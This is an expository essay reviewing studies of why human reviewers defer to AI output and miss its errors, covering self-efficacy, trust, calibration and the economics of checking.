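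For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and said whether they had thought critically in each. For many, this meant inspecting the output, for instance by comparing it with other sources or checking that code ran. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in evaluating what the AI produced.

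The rating of confidence in evaluating output is very close to a reviewer's self-efficacy. Each extra point on it was associated with 36% higher odds of critical thinking. An extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself was associated with 30% higher odds, and an extra point of confidence in the AI with half the odds. Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of tasks. From that baseline, one extra point would change the probability to about 66% for confidence in evaluating output, 65% for confidence in doing the task and 42% for confidence in the AI. The two estimates for people's confidence in themselves were also much less certain than the one for confidence in the AI. Workers' confidence in the AI therefore seems to matter more than their confidence in themselves, although both matter.

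Some participants said they accepted the AI's version by default because they doubted that they could check the grammar of a text or write a legal letter. Others (58 of the 319) described trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was right. It is hard to tell from such answers whether participants lacked knowledge or confidence in their knowledge.

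All three surveys rely on self-reports, and none counted missed errors. People who consider themselves experts may also like to think of themselves as critical thinkers. Lee and colleagues asked about past tasks, and someone who missed an error can sincerely remember having been careful.

### Where the theory fits reviewers badly

Students who check an essay are protecting their own learning and grades, while reviewers are mostly protecting other people. In security surveys, beliefs about a threat predicted behavior less well when the threat was to somebody else. Reviewers may fear blame instead. One pharmacist in the Microsoft survey double-checked a document for her professional record because a mistake could have led to her suspension. A labeler whose answers are pooled with thousands of others faces no similar risk, no matter how much damage a wrong label might do.

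The theory also doesn't account for the AI, which is a more basic problem. Self-efficacy concerns one person and one task. That is enough for quitting smoking, which nobody can do for the smoker. But a reviewer already has an answer from a system that may be better at the task than she is, so she may defer even when her self-efficacy is high. For example, she may be sure that she reads emissions tables correctly 95% of the time and still accept the AI's figure because she thinks the AI is right 99% of the time.

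Her opinion of the AI could be expressed through the three existing beliefs. If she thinks the AI is excellent, she will see errors as unlikely, so vulnerability is low. She will think any correction she makes is probably a mistake, so response efficacy is low. She will also think the few remaining errors are probably subtle, which lowers her self-efficacy for finding them. I think this classification works, but a questionnaire that measured the three beliefs separately would show three weak beliefs without showing that they have a common cause.

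A reviewer who overrules an AI output to protect people can also do harm, because she introduces an error if the output was correct. This differs from computer security, where researchers can usually treat more protection as better because installing an antivirus program rarely makes a computer less safe. Protection motivation theory can help predict whether a reviewer will try to protect people, but whether she succeeds depends on how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

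### Trust minus self-confidence

Automation researchers have long explained reliance as the result of people comparing the machine with themselves. In a 1994 study, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, parts of which could be controlled either by hand or automatically. The operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when it didn't.

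Suppose one operator rates her trust in the automation at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6, while another rates them at 5 and 3. The difference is 2 for both, so we should expect them to use the automation about equally, even though the first is twice as confident in herself. A training course that makes reviewers feel more capable may therefore not reduce deference if it also raises their trust in the AI.

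Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same pattern in a simulated warehouse, where participants with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not increase its use, but it did not lower self-confidence either, so the result fits the difference rule. In two further experiments, where participants had to detect hostile ships, they used the automation to different degrees at the easiest and hardest levels, and how demanding the work felt also affected its use. People may therefore hand over work because it is demanding, without becoming less confident in their own ability.

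Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people depend on automation. Pooling earlier studies, Patton found an average correlation of only 0.13 between the two, which means trust accounts for less than 2% of the variation in dependence. Trust was more strongly correlated with how much people looked at the automation, at −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to monitor it less. This is a concern for human review because reviewers can't find errors in outputs they don't look at.

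The operators in all these studies decided whether to use a machine rather than reviewing its finished output. A plant controller or a ship detector is also a much narrower system than a language model.

### Handing cases over to an AI

In Spitzer and Holstein's delegation experiment, participants rated both themselves and the AI on every case before keeping it or handing it over. Each participant got twelve cases, each describing a person from US census data by age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and the task was to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 77% of the time, but participants did not see its predictions and got no feedback. Afterwards they solved all twelve cases themselves so that the researchers could score their delegation choices.

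The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 60. One group got no extra information. Another saw charts of how the four characteristics relate to income, a third saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varies with those characteristics, and the fourth saw both.

None of the charts detectably weakened the link between people's general rating of their own ability and their ratings of themselves on individual cases. Someone whose general rating was 10 points higher (out of 100) rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on individual cases. The charts had more effect on people's tendency to rate the AI higher on individual cases than in general. Without any charts, people rated the AI about 75 on individual cases and 65 in general. Among those who saw only the charts of the AI's accuracy, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be chance. But it was still 8.5 points among people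 who saw both kinds of chart, so more information didn't always improve people's judgment of the AI.

Self-doubt on a particular case strongly predicted handing it to the AI. The researchers measured how far people's ratings of themselves and the AI on each case lay above or below their general ratings. Without charts of the AI's accuracy, a regression predicting the log-odds of delegating gave coefficients of −3.07 for the self-rating and 1.12 for the AI rating, so feeling less able than usual predicted delegation nearly three times as strongly as thinking the AI better than usual. With the charts, the coefficients were about −4.2 and 3.3, so people acted more on both judgments, especially their judgment of the AI.

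These choices made much less difference to accuracy. When participants rated themselves above their usual level, the final answer was slightly less likely to be right (a coefficient of −0.36). Spitzer and Holstein interpret this as overconfidence, in which people kept cases they should have handed to the AI. Rating the AI higher than usual had no clear effect on accuracy, and the charts did not detectably change either relationship.

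In the same study, people delegated cases to the AI more often when they felt less able than usual, and this seems to have improved the outcomes slightly. They had little experience with the task, however (they rated their familiarity at 2.5 out of 6), and a radiologist's doubts could be a better or worse guide to when to defer. The researchers randomly assigned the charts but not people's beliefs, so we can't be sure that self-doubt caused anyone to delegate.

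### Asking for advice and missing what it leaves out

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, used a more open task. They asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it and in what a generative AI would tell them. They could then click a button to get a plan that GPT-4 had written. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each plan.

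Participants asked for the AI's plan on 81% of occasions. A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of asking to about a fifth, while the same rise in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about five. The researchers found no sign that one effect depended on the other. These nearly equal and opposite effects are very close to Lee and Moray's rule, although the task had nothing to do with running a plant.

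Self-confidence mattered much less once people had the AI's advice. Each additional standard deviation of self-confidence lowered the similarity between a person's final plan and the AI's by just 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans from people who asked for advice were over 80% similar to the AI's. Self-doubt seems to have mattered mainly for whether people looked at the AI's answer, and reviewers don't have that choice, since the answer is normally on their screen from the start.

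The missing step is the closest thing in this experiment to a planted error. It appeared in 30% of the plans that people wrote without asking for advice, but in only 15% of the plans from people who had asked. People who ask may be worse planners, so in a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would see the AI's plans and removed more steps from them. People without advice included 25% of the missing steps, compared with 18% for people with advice. Given the random assignment, the advice itself must have made people more likely to miss what it left out.

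The advice also made their plans better overall. Plans made with advice contained 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% without it. A manager could reasonably accept a missing item in exchange for a better overall plan for a camping trip, but that is less attractive when the missing item is a drug allergy.

More self-confident participants in the second experiment included more of the missing steps, and this was so with and without advice. They also wrote more complete plans. The simplest explanation is that they were better at planning events and knew it. (Seeing the AI's plan also raised people's confidence in themselves, which is a separate problem.)

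### Teachers who left an AI's mark alone

These experiments mostly tested laypeople. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested professionals on a task much closer to review. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers received a student's exercise in their own subject with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and was asked what mark it deserved. The exercise had five answers, and teachers got a list of which were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. In the other, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. Teachers were randomly assigned to a version, and randomly told that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

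The researchers measured the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. The average gap was 1.38 under the colleague label and 1.58 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. Most of the gap was present even when the error was attributed to a colleague.

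The AI label made no detectable difference when the proposed mark was too lenient. That estimate was very uncertain (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks could have gone unnoticed. But a joint analysis of both versions did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

Teachers could see from the list which answers were right, so they needed little special ability to find the error. The experiment therefore isolates deference to a label and is a poor test of self-doubt. A teacher can be certain that four out of five answers are correct and still hesitate to overrule a grading system, for instance because she suspects that it applies a stricter standard.

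The results for different kinds of teachers don't fit the self-doubt explanation well either. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or called themselves good with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but if low self-efficacy were the main cause of deference, we would hardly expect the effect to be clearest among the more educated and technologically confident. Teachers who are confident with technology may not be confident in their marking, though, and they may have a better opinion of AI. Their trust minus self-confidence could then be high even if they think well of their own marking.

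In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness as a sign of competence. In support, the researchers' analysis of teachers' ratings of the grader attributes 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. But the article also reports that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify leaving its mark alone. The evidence that the label affected harsh marks is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

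Professionals do not always defer to a capable AI, and sometimes give it too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence when the two overlapped.

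### When deference is reasonable

People who doubt their own ability may be judging it accurately. A doctor, for example, may know that the hospital's tool is more accurate than she is.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reviewer and the AI make their mistakes independently. On cases like this one, the reviewer is right with probability *c* and the AI with probability *q*. They can disagree because the reviewer is right and the AI wrong, which has probability *c*(1 − *q*), or because the AI is right and the reviewer wrong, which has probability *q*(1 − *c*). The reviewer should keep her own answer if the first is larger:

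*c*(1 − *q*) > *q*(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *c* > *q*.

A reviewer should overrule the AI exactly when she is more likely to be right than it is. This is Lee and Moray's rule, with trust and self-confidence expressed as probabilities. Following the rule isn't a bias, but it can lead her to the wrong decision if she misjudges either probability.

In a hypothetical case, two labelers each feel 70% sure of their answers, and both defer whenever they disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The first labeler really is right 70% of the time. When she and the AI disagree, she is right in about 21 cases out of 100, so deferring is the best she can do. The second is right 95% of the time without realizing it. She is right in about 68 of every 100 disagreements, and all of those corrections are lost when she defers. More confidence would help only the second labeler.

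The relevant *q* is the AI's accuracy on the kind of case at hand, which may differ greatly from its overall accuracy. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 40% of the time when a figure depends on an unusual accounting rule. A reviewer who is 70% sure of her own answer should overrule it on those cases, but if she knows only the overall figure, she will defer where her review is most useful.

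The evidence on whether people's doubts track their skill is mixed. In the second event-planning experiment, the more confident people did better work, which suggests that confidence partly reflected ability. In the income experiment, when people doubted their judgment on a particular case, deferring to the AI seems to have been the right choice slightly more often than not. But Patton describes a 1995 study by Victor Riley that found no correlation between how accurate people were without automation and how much they used it. If people deferred because they were less skilled, we would expect the less accurate ones to have used the automation more.

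In the surveys, workers who doubt their ability to evaluate output report less critical thinking, but a lack of knowledge could be causing both the doubt and the lack of scrutiny. If so, raising their self-efficacy would achieve nothing, or make them overrule the AI when they shouldn't. To find out whether doubt itself causes deference, researchers have to change people's belief in their ability without changing the ability itself. Maddux and Rogers did roughly this for smokers' intentions.

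Some experiments with AI come close to testing whether self-doubt leads to deference. Spitzer and Holstein describe one by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI passed some cases to people, which raised their self-efficacy and, with it, their performance. In another, by Li and colleagues, showing people how confident the AI was gradually changed their confidence in themselves, and the change persisted without the AI. Yin and colleagues found that telling people a model's accuracy affects how much they rely on it. So experimenters can change how people judge both their own ability and the AI's. But none of these experiments studied people who review AI output for a living, and they don't show whether self-doubt makes such people let errors through.

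It is also unclear how to raise a reviewer's self-confidence in practice. Letting people do the task by hand first may seem natural, and Patton cites a study by Moray and colleagues in which operators who began that way were more confident in their own performance. But by Patton's account, a study by de Vries and colleagues found that trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who had started with the automation. The first result would support starting reviewers on manual work to reduce deference, while the second would support starting them with the automation.

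A fairly inexpensive study could test this directly with working labelers. Everyone would check the same tables, some with planted errors, and give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Halfway through, the researchers would truthfully tell a random half of the labelers about errors they had caught and the other half about errors they had missed. If self-doubt causes deference, labelers who had heard about their misses should more often abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, even when their first answers are as accurate as the other group's. They might also abandon more wrong answers for the AI's right ones. Whether the doubt did harm would depend on which happened more often.

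## How AI help can make reviewers feel more capable than they are

Making reviewers feel more capable may help if self-doubt leads them to defer, but it may also make them check less carefully. A labeler who is sure she would spot a wrong figure may decide that a quick look is enough. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver has argued since the early 2000s that higher self-efficacy can reduce effort in this way, though Bandura strongly disagreed. Experiments have since found that help from an AI can make people surer of their answers while making the answers worse.

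### When feeling able reduces effort

Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) acknowledged in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* that hundreds of studies had linked higher self-efficacy to better performance. Those studies compared people with each other, but several studies that followed the same people over time had linked higher self-efficacy to worse performance.

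Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose one labeler usually rates her ability at 8 out of 10 and catches 80% of errors, while a colleague rates his at 5 and catches 60%. The labeler with higher self-efficacy does better work. But on a day when she rates herself 9, she may read less carefully and catch only 75%. Du's survey of students who use AI would pick up only the first pattern, because it compared students with each other at one point in time.

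Vancouver's explanation comes from perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to close the gap between how things are and how they want them to be. A labeler who feels very capable sees a smaller gap between the table in front of her and a properly checked one, so she puts in less work.

In *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, Vancouver and a colleague followed 63 undergraduates through five class exams. When students felt more able than usual before an exam, they reported less motivation and did worse. Luck could explain part of the drop in scores, because a student who does unusually well by chance will feel more able before the next exam and will probably score lower on it, however hard she works. Luck explains the drop in motivation less well.

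*Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Higher self-efficacy reduced people's motivation and the quality of their work. It also increased the number of tasks they took on, apparently because they put less into each. A labeler who reacted this way would get through more tables but check each one less well, and her manager might mistake that for productivity.

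Bandura replied with the goal-setting researcher Edwin Locke in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They argued that people create gaps between their goals and their performance as well as closing them, because they set harder goals once they feel able to reach them. They also cited nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy improved motivation and performance. The dispute became rather bitter. In 2012 Bandura published a table of methodological deficiencies in this line of research. Vancouver used an Ohio University web page to answer the 20 that concerned his own papers, calling 15 false or mostly false and five true but trivial.

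The meta-analyses don't settle the matter, because a positive link across people is compatible with a negative one within each person. Bandura's point about goals is stronger, but it applies to some jobs better than others. A confident salesperson can aim for more sales, whereas a labeler who has found nothing wrong in a table has no obvious harder goal, so coasting seems more likely in her job than in many others. The negative effect within a person is usually weak, though, and some studies don't find it.

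Self-efficacy may also make people more willing to start a task but less willing to spend time on it once they have. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, describe an experiment by Vancouver and colleagues in which people tried to click on squares moving around a screen. Before each round, participants learned how big the square would be and chose how long to spend on it, up to 10 seconds. They felt more able to hit large squares and skipped them less often than small ones, but gave them less time when they did attempt them.

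Spending less time on each problem can be sensible when time is limited. Beck and Schmidt gave students 42 maths problems in six blocks, with either seven minutes per block or no time limit. When students with a limit felt 10 percentage points more certain than usual of doing well, they spent about 5 seconds less on each problem. Students without a limit spent about 12 seconds more when their certainty rose by the same amount. According to the fitted curves for students with a limit, as self-efficacy rose from low to moderate, the time per problem fell from 56 to 43 seconds and the share of right answers rose from 59% to 64%, because students reached more of the problems. As self-efficacy rose from moderate to high, the time fell to 29 seconds and the share of right answers fell back to 59%.

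A reviewer with a queue of outputs also has to trade speed against care, but with worse information than a student has. A student often notices when a sum doesn't work out, but a reviewer who overlooks an error gets no such sign that she is working too quickly.

### Programmers who were sure the code was right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something much closer to review. They had 36 programmers each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one written requirement but still passed the checks. Programmers could submit their work only once it passed, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered just the basics.

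One task was to add up each member's charges. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 programmers dealt with the refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that the code for another task wrongly merged classes held back to back. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how many defects programmers would catch in other code.

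After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. Of the 43 silent defects they missed, 34 were in solutions they had rated 4 or 5. Sending every solution rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer would therefore have caught at most nine of the 43. Confidence was slightly higher for caught defects than for missed ones (4.30 and 4.12 in the first half of the study), but the difference was too small to be useful. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, yet the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Both percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

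Most of the programmers who missed a defect had done more than click through. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required check. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code without naming anything to look for. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. A programmer who has run several tests has some reason to feel that she has checked, even if none of the tests could have exposed the error.

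Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then caught 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence in their solutions to these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### Why felt thoroughness was a better guide

The programmers also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Their ratings averaged 4.14 on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 3.49 on tasks where they missed it. Sixteen programmers caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

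A programmer who is asked how thorough she was can think back to what she did, such as how long she read and how many examples she ran. But she may not be able to see whether the code meets every requirement, and if she has missed the defect, nothing she knows about the code will lower her confidence when she is asked about that.

When programmers rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But those who usually gave themselves high ratings had not detectably checked more than those who usually gave themselves low ones. A company could perhaps use such ratings to notice when a reviewer is being less careful than usual, but not to tell which reviewers are careful.

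The link could also arise because finding and fixing a defect made programmers feel thorough. They gave their ratings after finishing the task, so someone who stumbled on the refund problem early would already have needed extra time to fix it and test the fix. That extra work could also explain why programmers took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed one. To use thoroughness ratings as a warning sign, researchers would need to collect them before reviewers know whether there is anything to fix.

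A visible failure seemed to make programmers more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. If the 11 tasks were independent, the second rate would be compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 41%, but they weren't quite independent because they came from only six people. The difference between the two rates is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the study tested many other relationships. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, which seems right. Overall, programmers caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that half of the study.

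### More confidence from right and wrong help

All 36 programmers worked with the agent, so the study can't show whether the agent raised their confidence. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people with and without AI in three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers in total. Participants worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

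In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

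Average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot. People with the chatbot got roughly 51% of the puzzles right overall, since it was wrong about half the time. Access to the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by about 12. People's confidence did not detectably fall when they happened to get more puzzles with a wrong AI answer.

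Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer cognitive surrender. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person still directs the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, people adopt the AI's decision as their own without noticing that they let it decide. That could explain why participants felt more certain. But the experiments recorded participants' answers, not their thoughts, so someone who checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would look the same as someone who never checked.

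Reports of the research give two rates for how often people accepted the chat's wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives about 80%, which comes from the first experiment alone (79.8%). The other rate, 73.2%, pools all three experiments. Both rates count only puzzles on which people opened the chat and got a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles overall.

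The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm from the wrong answers better than the higher rates do. The higher rates may seem more relevant to reviewers, who always see the AI's answer, but people may have opened the chat mainly for puzzles they couldn't solve. The wrong answers were also ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have given it without any help.

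### What money and feedback changed

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave a randomly chosen group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who opened the chat, this raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. It also lowered the share of its right answers they rejected from 12.4% to 7.8%, which suggests they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the chatbot.

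If rejected wrong answers count as hits, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2:

without money and feedback: d′ = z(0.200) − z(0.124) ≈ 0.3

with money and feedback: d′ = z(0.423) − z(0.078) ≈ 1.2

People became considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while their confidence showed no reliable change. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same group got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which helped. The feedback would be harder for reviewers to get, because someone has to know the right answer to give it.

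In this experiment, each extra 10 points of confidence on a puzzle still went with 22% higher odds of a right answer. But average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so it wouldn't have shown that the chatbot had started making mistakes.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can pass an output to someone else if she notices that she isn't sure about it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a similar situation in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let people decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong.

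The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. With money at stake, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
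| Same, with reminders of the stakes and no ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings and no money at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. But they got only 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without AI, so some of them must have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. With money at stake, people with AI got 17% right and declined to answer only 2%, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

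Marcoccia and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, this can't be sensible delegation. The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to trip up the AI, and someone who had found AI reliable on other facts could reasonably have expected it to know about films. Most reviewers work with an AI that is usually right, and the experiments don't show whether such an AI would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

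The last experiment matters most for reviewers because people saw the AI's answer without asking for it. The effect was about as large as when they had to ask. If a company relies on reviewers to flag doubtful cases, showing them the AI's answer could therefore reduce the number they flag, and the company could mistake the low number for a sign of good outputs.

### Confidence that rubs off from the AI

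People's confidence can also move toward the AI's when the AI hasn't improved their judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the same task as in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it showed with each prediction averaged 80.4%.

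People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's figure of 80.4% while they worked with it, and afterwards it was still closer than at the start. Their accuracy without help was about 64% and did not detectably change between stages. Someone who started out 65% sure on average was about right, so moving toward 80% would make her calibration worse. Someone who started out 95% sure would become better calibrated, but only because the AI's figure lay between her confidence and her accuracy.

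The AI either gave advice, worked as an equal partner, or made the decision while the person supervised. People's confidence moved toward the AI's to a similar degree in all three roles. The supervisors were the most like reviewers, but they couldn't stop or correct the AI. They gave their own prediction and then saw the AI's, which became final. Real reviewers can reject an output, and knowing this may make them more careful.

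Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect. Their confidence in the last stage was then no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. People who got no feedback had little besides the AI's confidence to judge themselves by, so it understandably influenced them. If the AI's certainty raised a reviewer's trust in it as much as it raised her self-confidence, she might defer just as often as before.

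*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people problems like those in the entrance test for US law schools. People who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The least skilled people normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI that difference shrank or disappeared. Koch's explanation is that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of that quality comes from the AI. A doctor who signs well-written AI drafts all day could make the same mistake and overestimate how well she checks them.

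### What carries over to reviewers

Most of these people were trying to answer questions correctly with AI advice, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether the AI is right, which gives her more reason to be suspicious. She may also learn over months which errors her system makes, while the people in the film experiments answered six questions. For both reasons, the experiments could make reviewers look worse than they are.

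But a reviewer's system may err far less often than the ones in these studies. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles was wrong about half the time, and the coding agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three. A reviewer whose system errs once in 50 outputs will nearly always be right to approve, so she will have even less reason to doubt herself.

The finding that confidence is a poor guide to missed errors is the most likely to carry over. It comes from programmers who were responsible for handing in an agent's code, and we can expect it elsewhere because people can't allow for a defect they haven't noticed. But the tasks were short and done in a laboratory, and professional developers working on their own company's code might know better where to look. It is less certain that AI advice will raise reviewers' confidence as much as it did for people answering film questions.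 The negative effect of self-efficacy on effort is the least certain to carry over, because none of Vancouver's participants reviewed AI output.

### Whether level or calibration matters more

A reviewer's confidence in her own ability matters most when it is very low. In the clicking experiment, people often skipped the squares they felt unlikely to hit, and a labeler who thinks she has no chance of finding an error may not look for one. Some encouragement could help her. If a reviewer already checks, more self-efficacy may lead her to spend less time checking, which could do harm if she is less capable than she thinks.

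Reviewers who overestimate their ability can also intervene too much. Koch cites a study by He and colleagues in which people who overestimated their competence relied too little on AI advice. Such a reviewer would reject correct outputs, while another who feels just as capable might approve incorrect ones after a quick look. Because high self-efficacy can lead to opposite mistakes, its level is a poor target for a company that wants better reviews.

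Calibration is a better target, but reviewers need to be calibrated about their self-efficacy for finding errors, i.e. how many of the wrong outputs they would catch. Calibrated confidence in the outputs is not enough. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and a reviewer approves everything and says each time that she is 98% sure the output is right. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, but she catches no errors.

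She also needs to know which errors she tends to miss. Suppose a labeler catches 82% of misspelt or invented values but only 31% of misapplied rules, like the workers in the emissions experiment. She checks 200 wrong figures, 100 of each type, and can send 100 of them to an accountant, who catches every error. If she believes she catches 56% of errors of any type, she is right on average but has no reason to send one figure rather than another. If she chooses at random, the two of them will catch about 156 errors. If she knows that rules are her weak point and sends those figures, they will catch 182.

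Some evidence from research on advice-taking supports putting calibration first. According to Koch, Ma and colleagues found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly and did better with it. Nobody seems to have compared raising reviewers' self-efficacy with improving its calibration on the same job. The programmers caught more defects in the second half without becoming more confident, and the puzzle solvers rejected more wrong answers without a reliable change in confidence. Evidently, people can check better without feeling surer. For reviewers who already check, training that corrects overconfidence therefore looks more promising than general encouragement.

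Good calibration doesn't replace skill. The beginners in the programming study missed five out of six silent defects. A beginner who knew this would still miss them, but she could ask a more experienced colleague to look at the code before she approved it.

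## Effort, rare errors and repeated approvals

A reviewer can know exactly how good she is at finding errors and still stop looking, because she rarely finds any. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who checks everything will confirm 99 outputs she could have approved unread for every error she might catch. Economists have modeled what it takes to keep someone checking, and their results suggest that it gets harder as AI improves.

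### When a check is worth making

A small model shows why. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a reviewer checks an output if

*p* × *d* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance she believes she has of spotting the error if there is one, *b* is what she gains from a catch, and *c* is what the check costs her. The gain can be money, but also praise or the satisfaction of having prevented harm.

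If a check costs her $1 worth of time and effort, these are the gains she needs before checking is worth her while:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | She thinks she would spot 80% of errors | She thinks she would spot 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $50 |
| 1% | $125 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $5,000 |

Self-efficacy affects the decision through *d*. A reviewer who thinks she would spot one error in five needs four times as much as one who thinks she would spot four in five. Her decision depends on this belief, not on her actual skill.

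The model also implies that self-efficacy matters only within a certain range of error rates. If a catch is worth $20 to both reviewers, the confident one checks when more than 6.25% of outputs are wrong, and the doubtful one when more than 25% are. Between those rates, raising the doubtful reviewer's confidence could get her to check. Below 5%, even someone certain of spotting every error would not check. If a company's AI errs once in 100 outputs, a course that made reviewers feel more capable would therefore not get them to check unless it also made catches more valuable or reduced the effort of checking.

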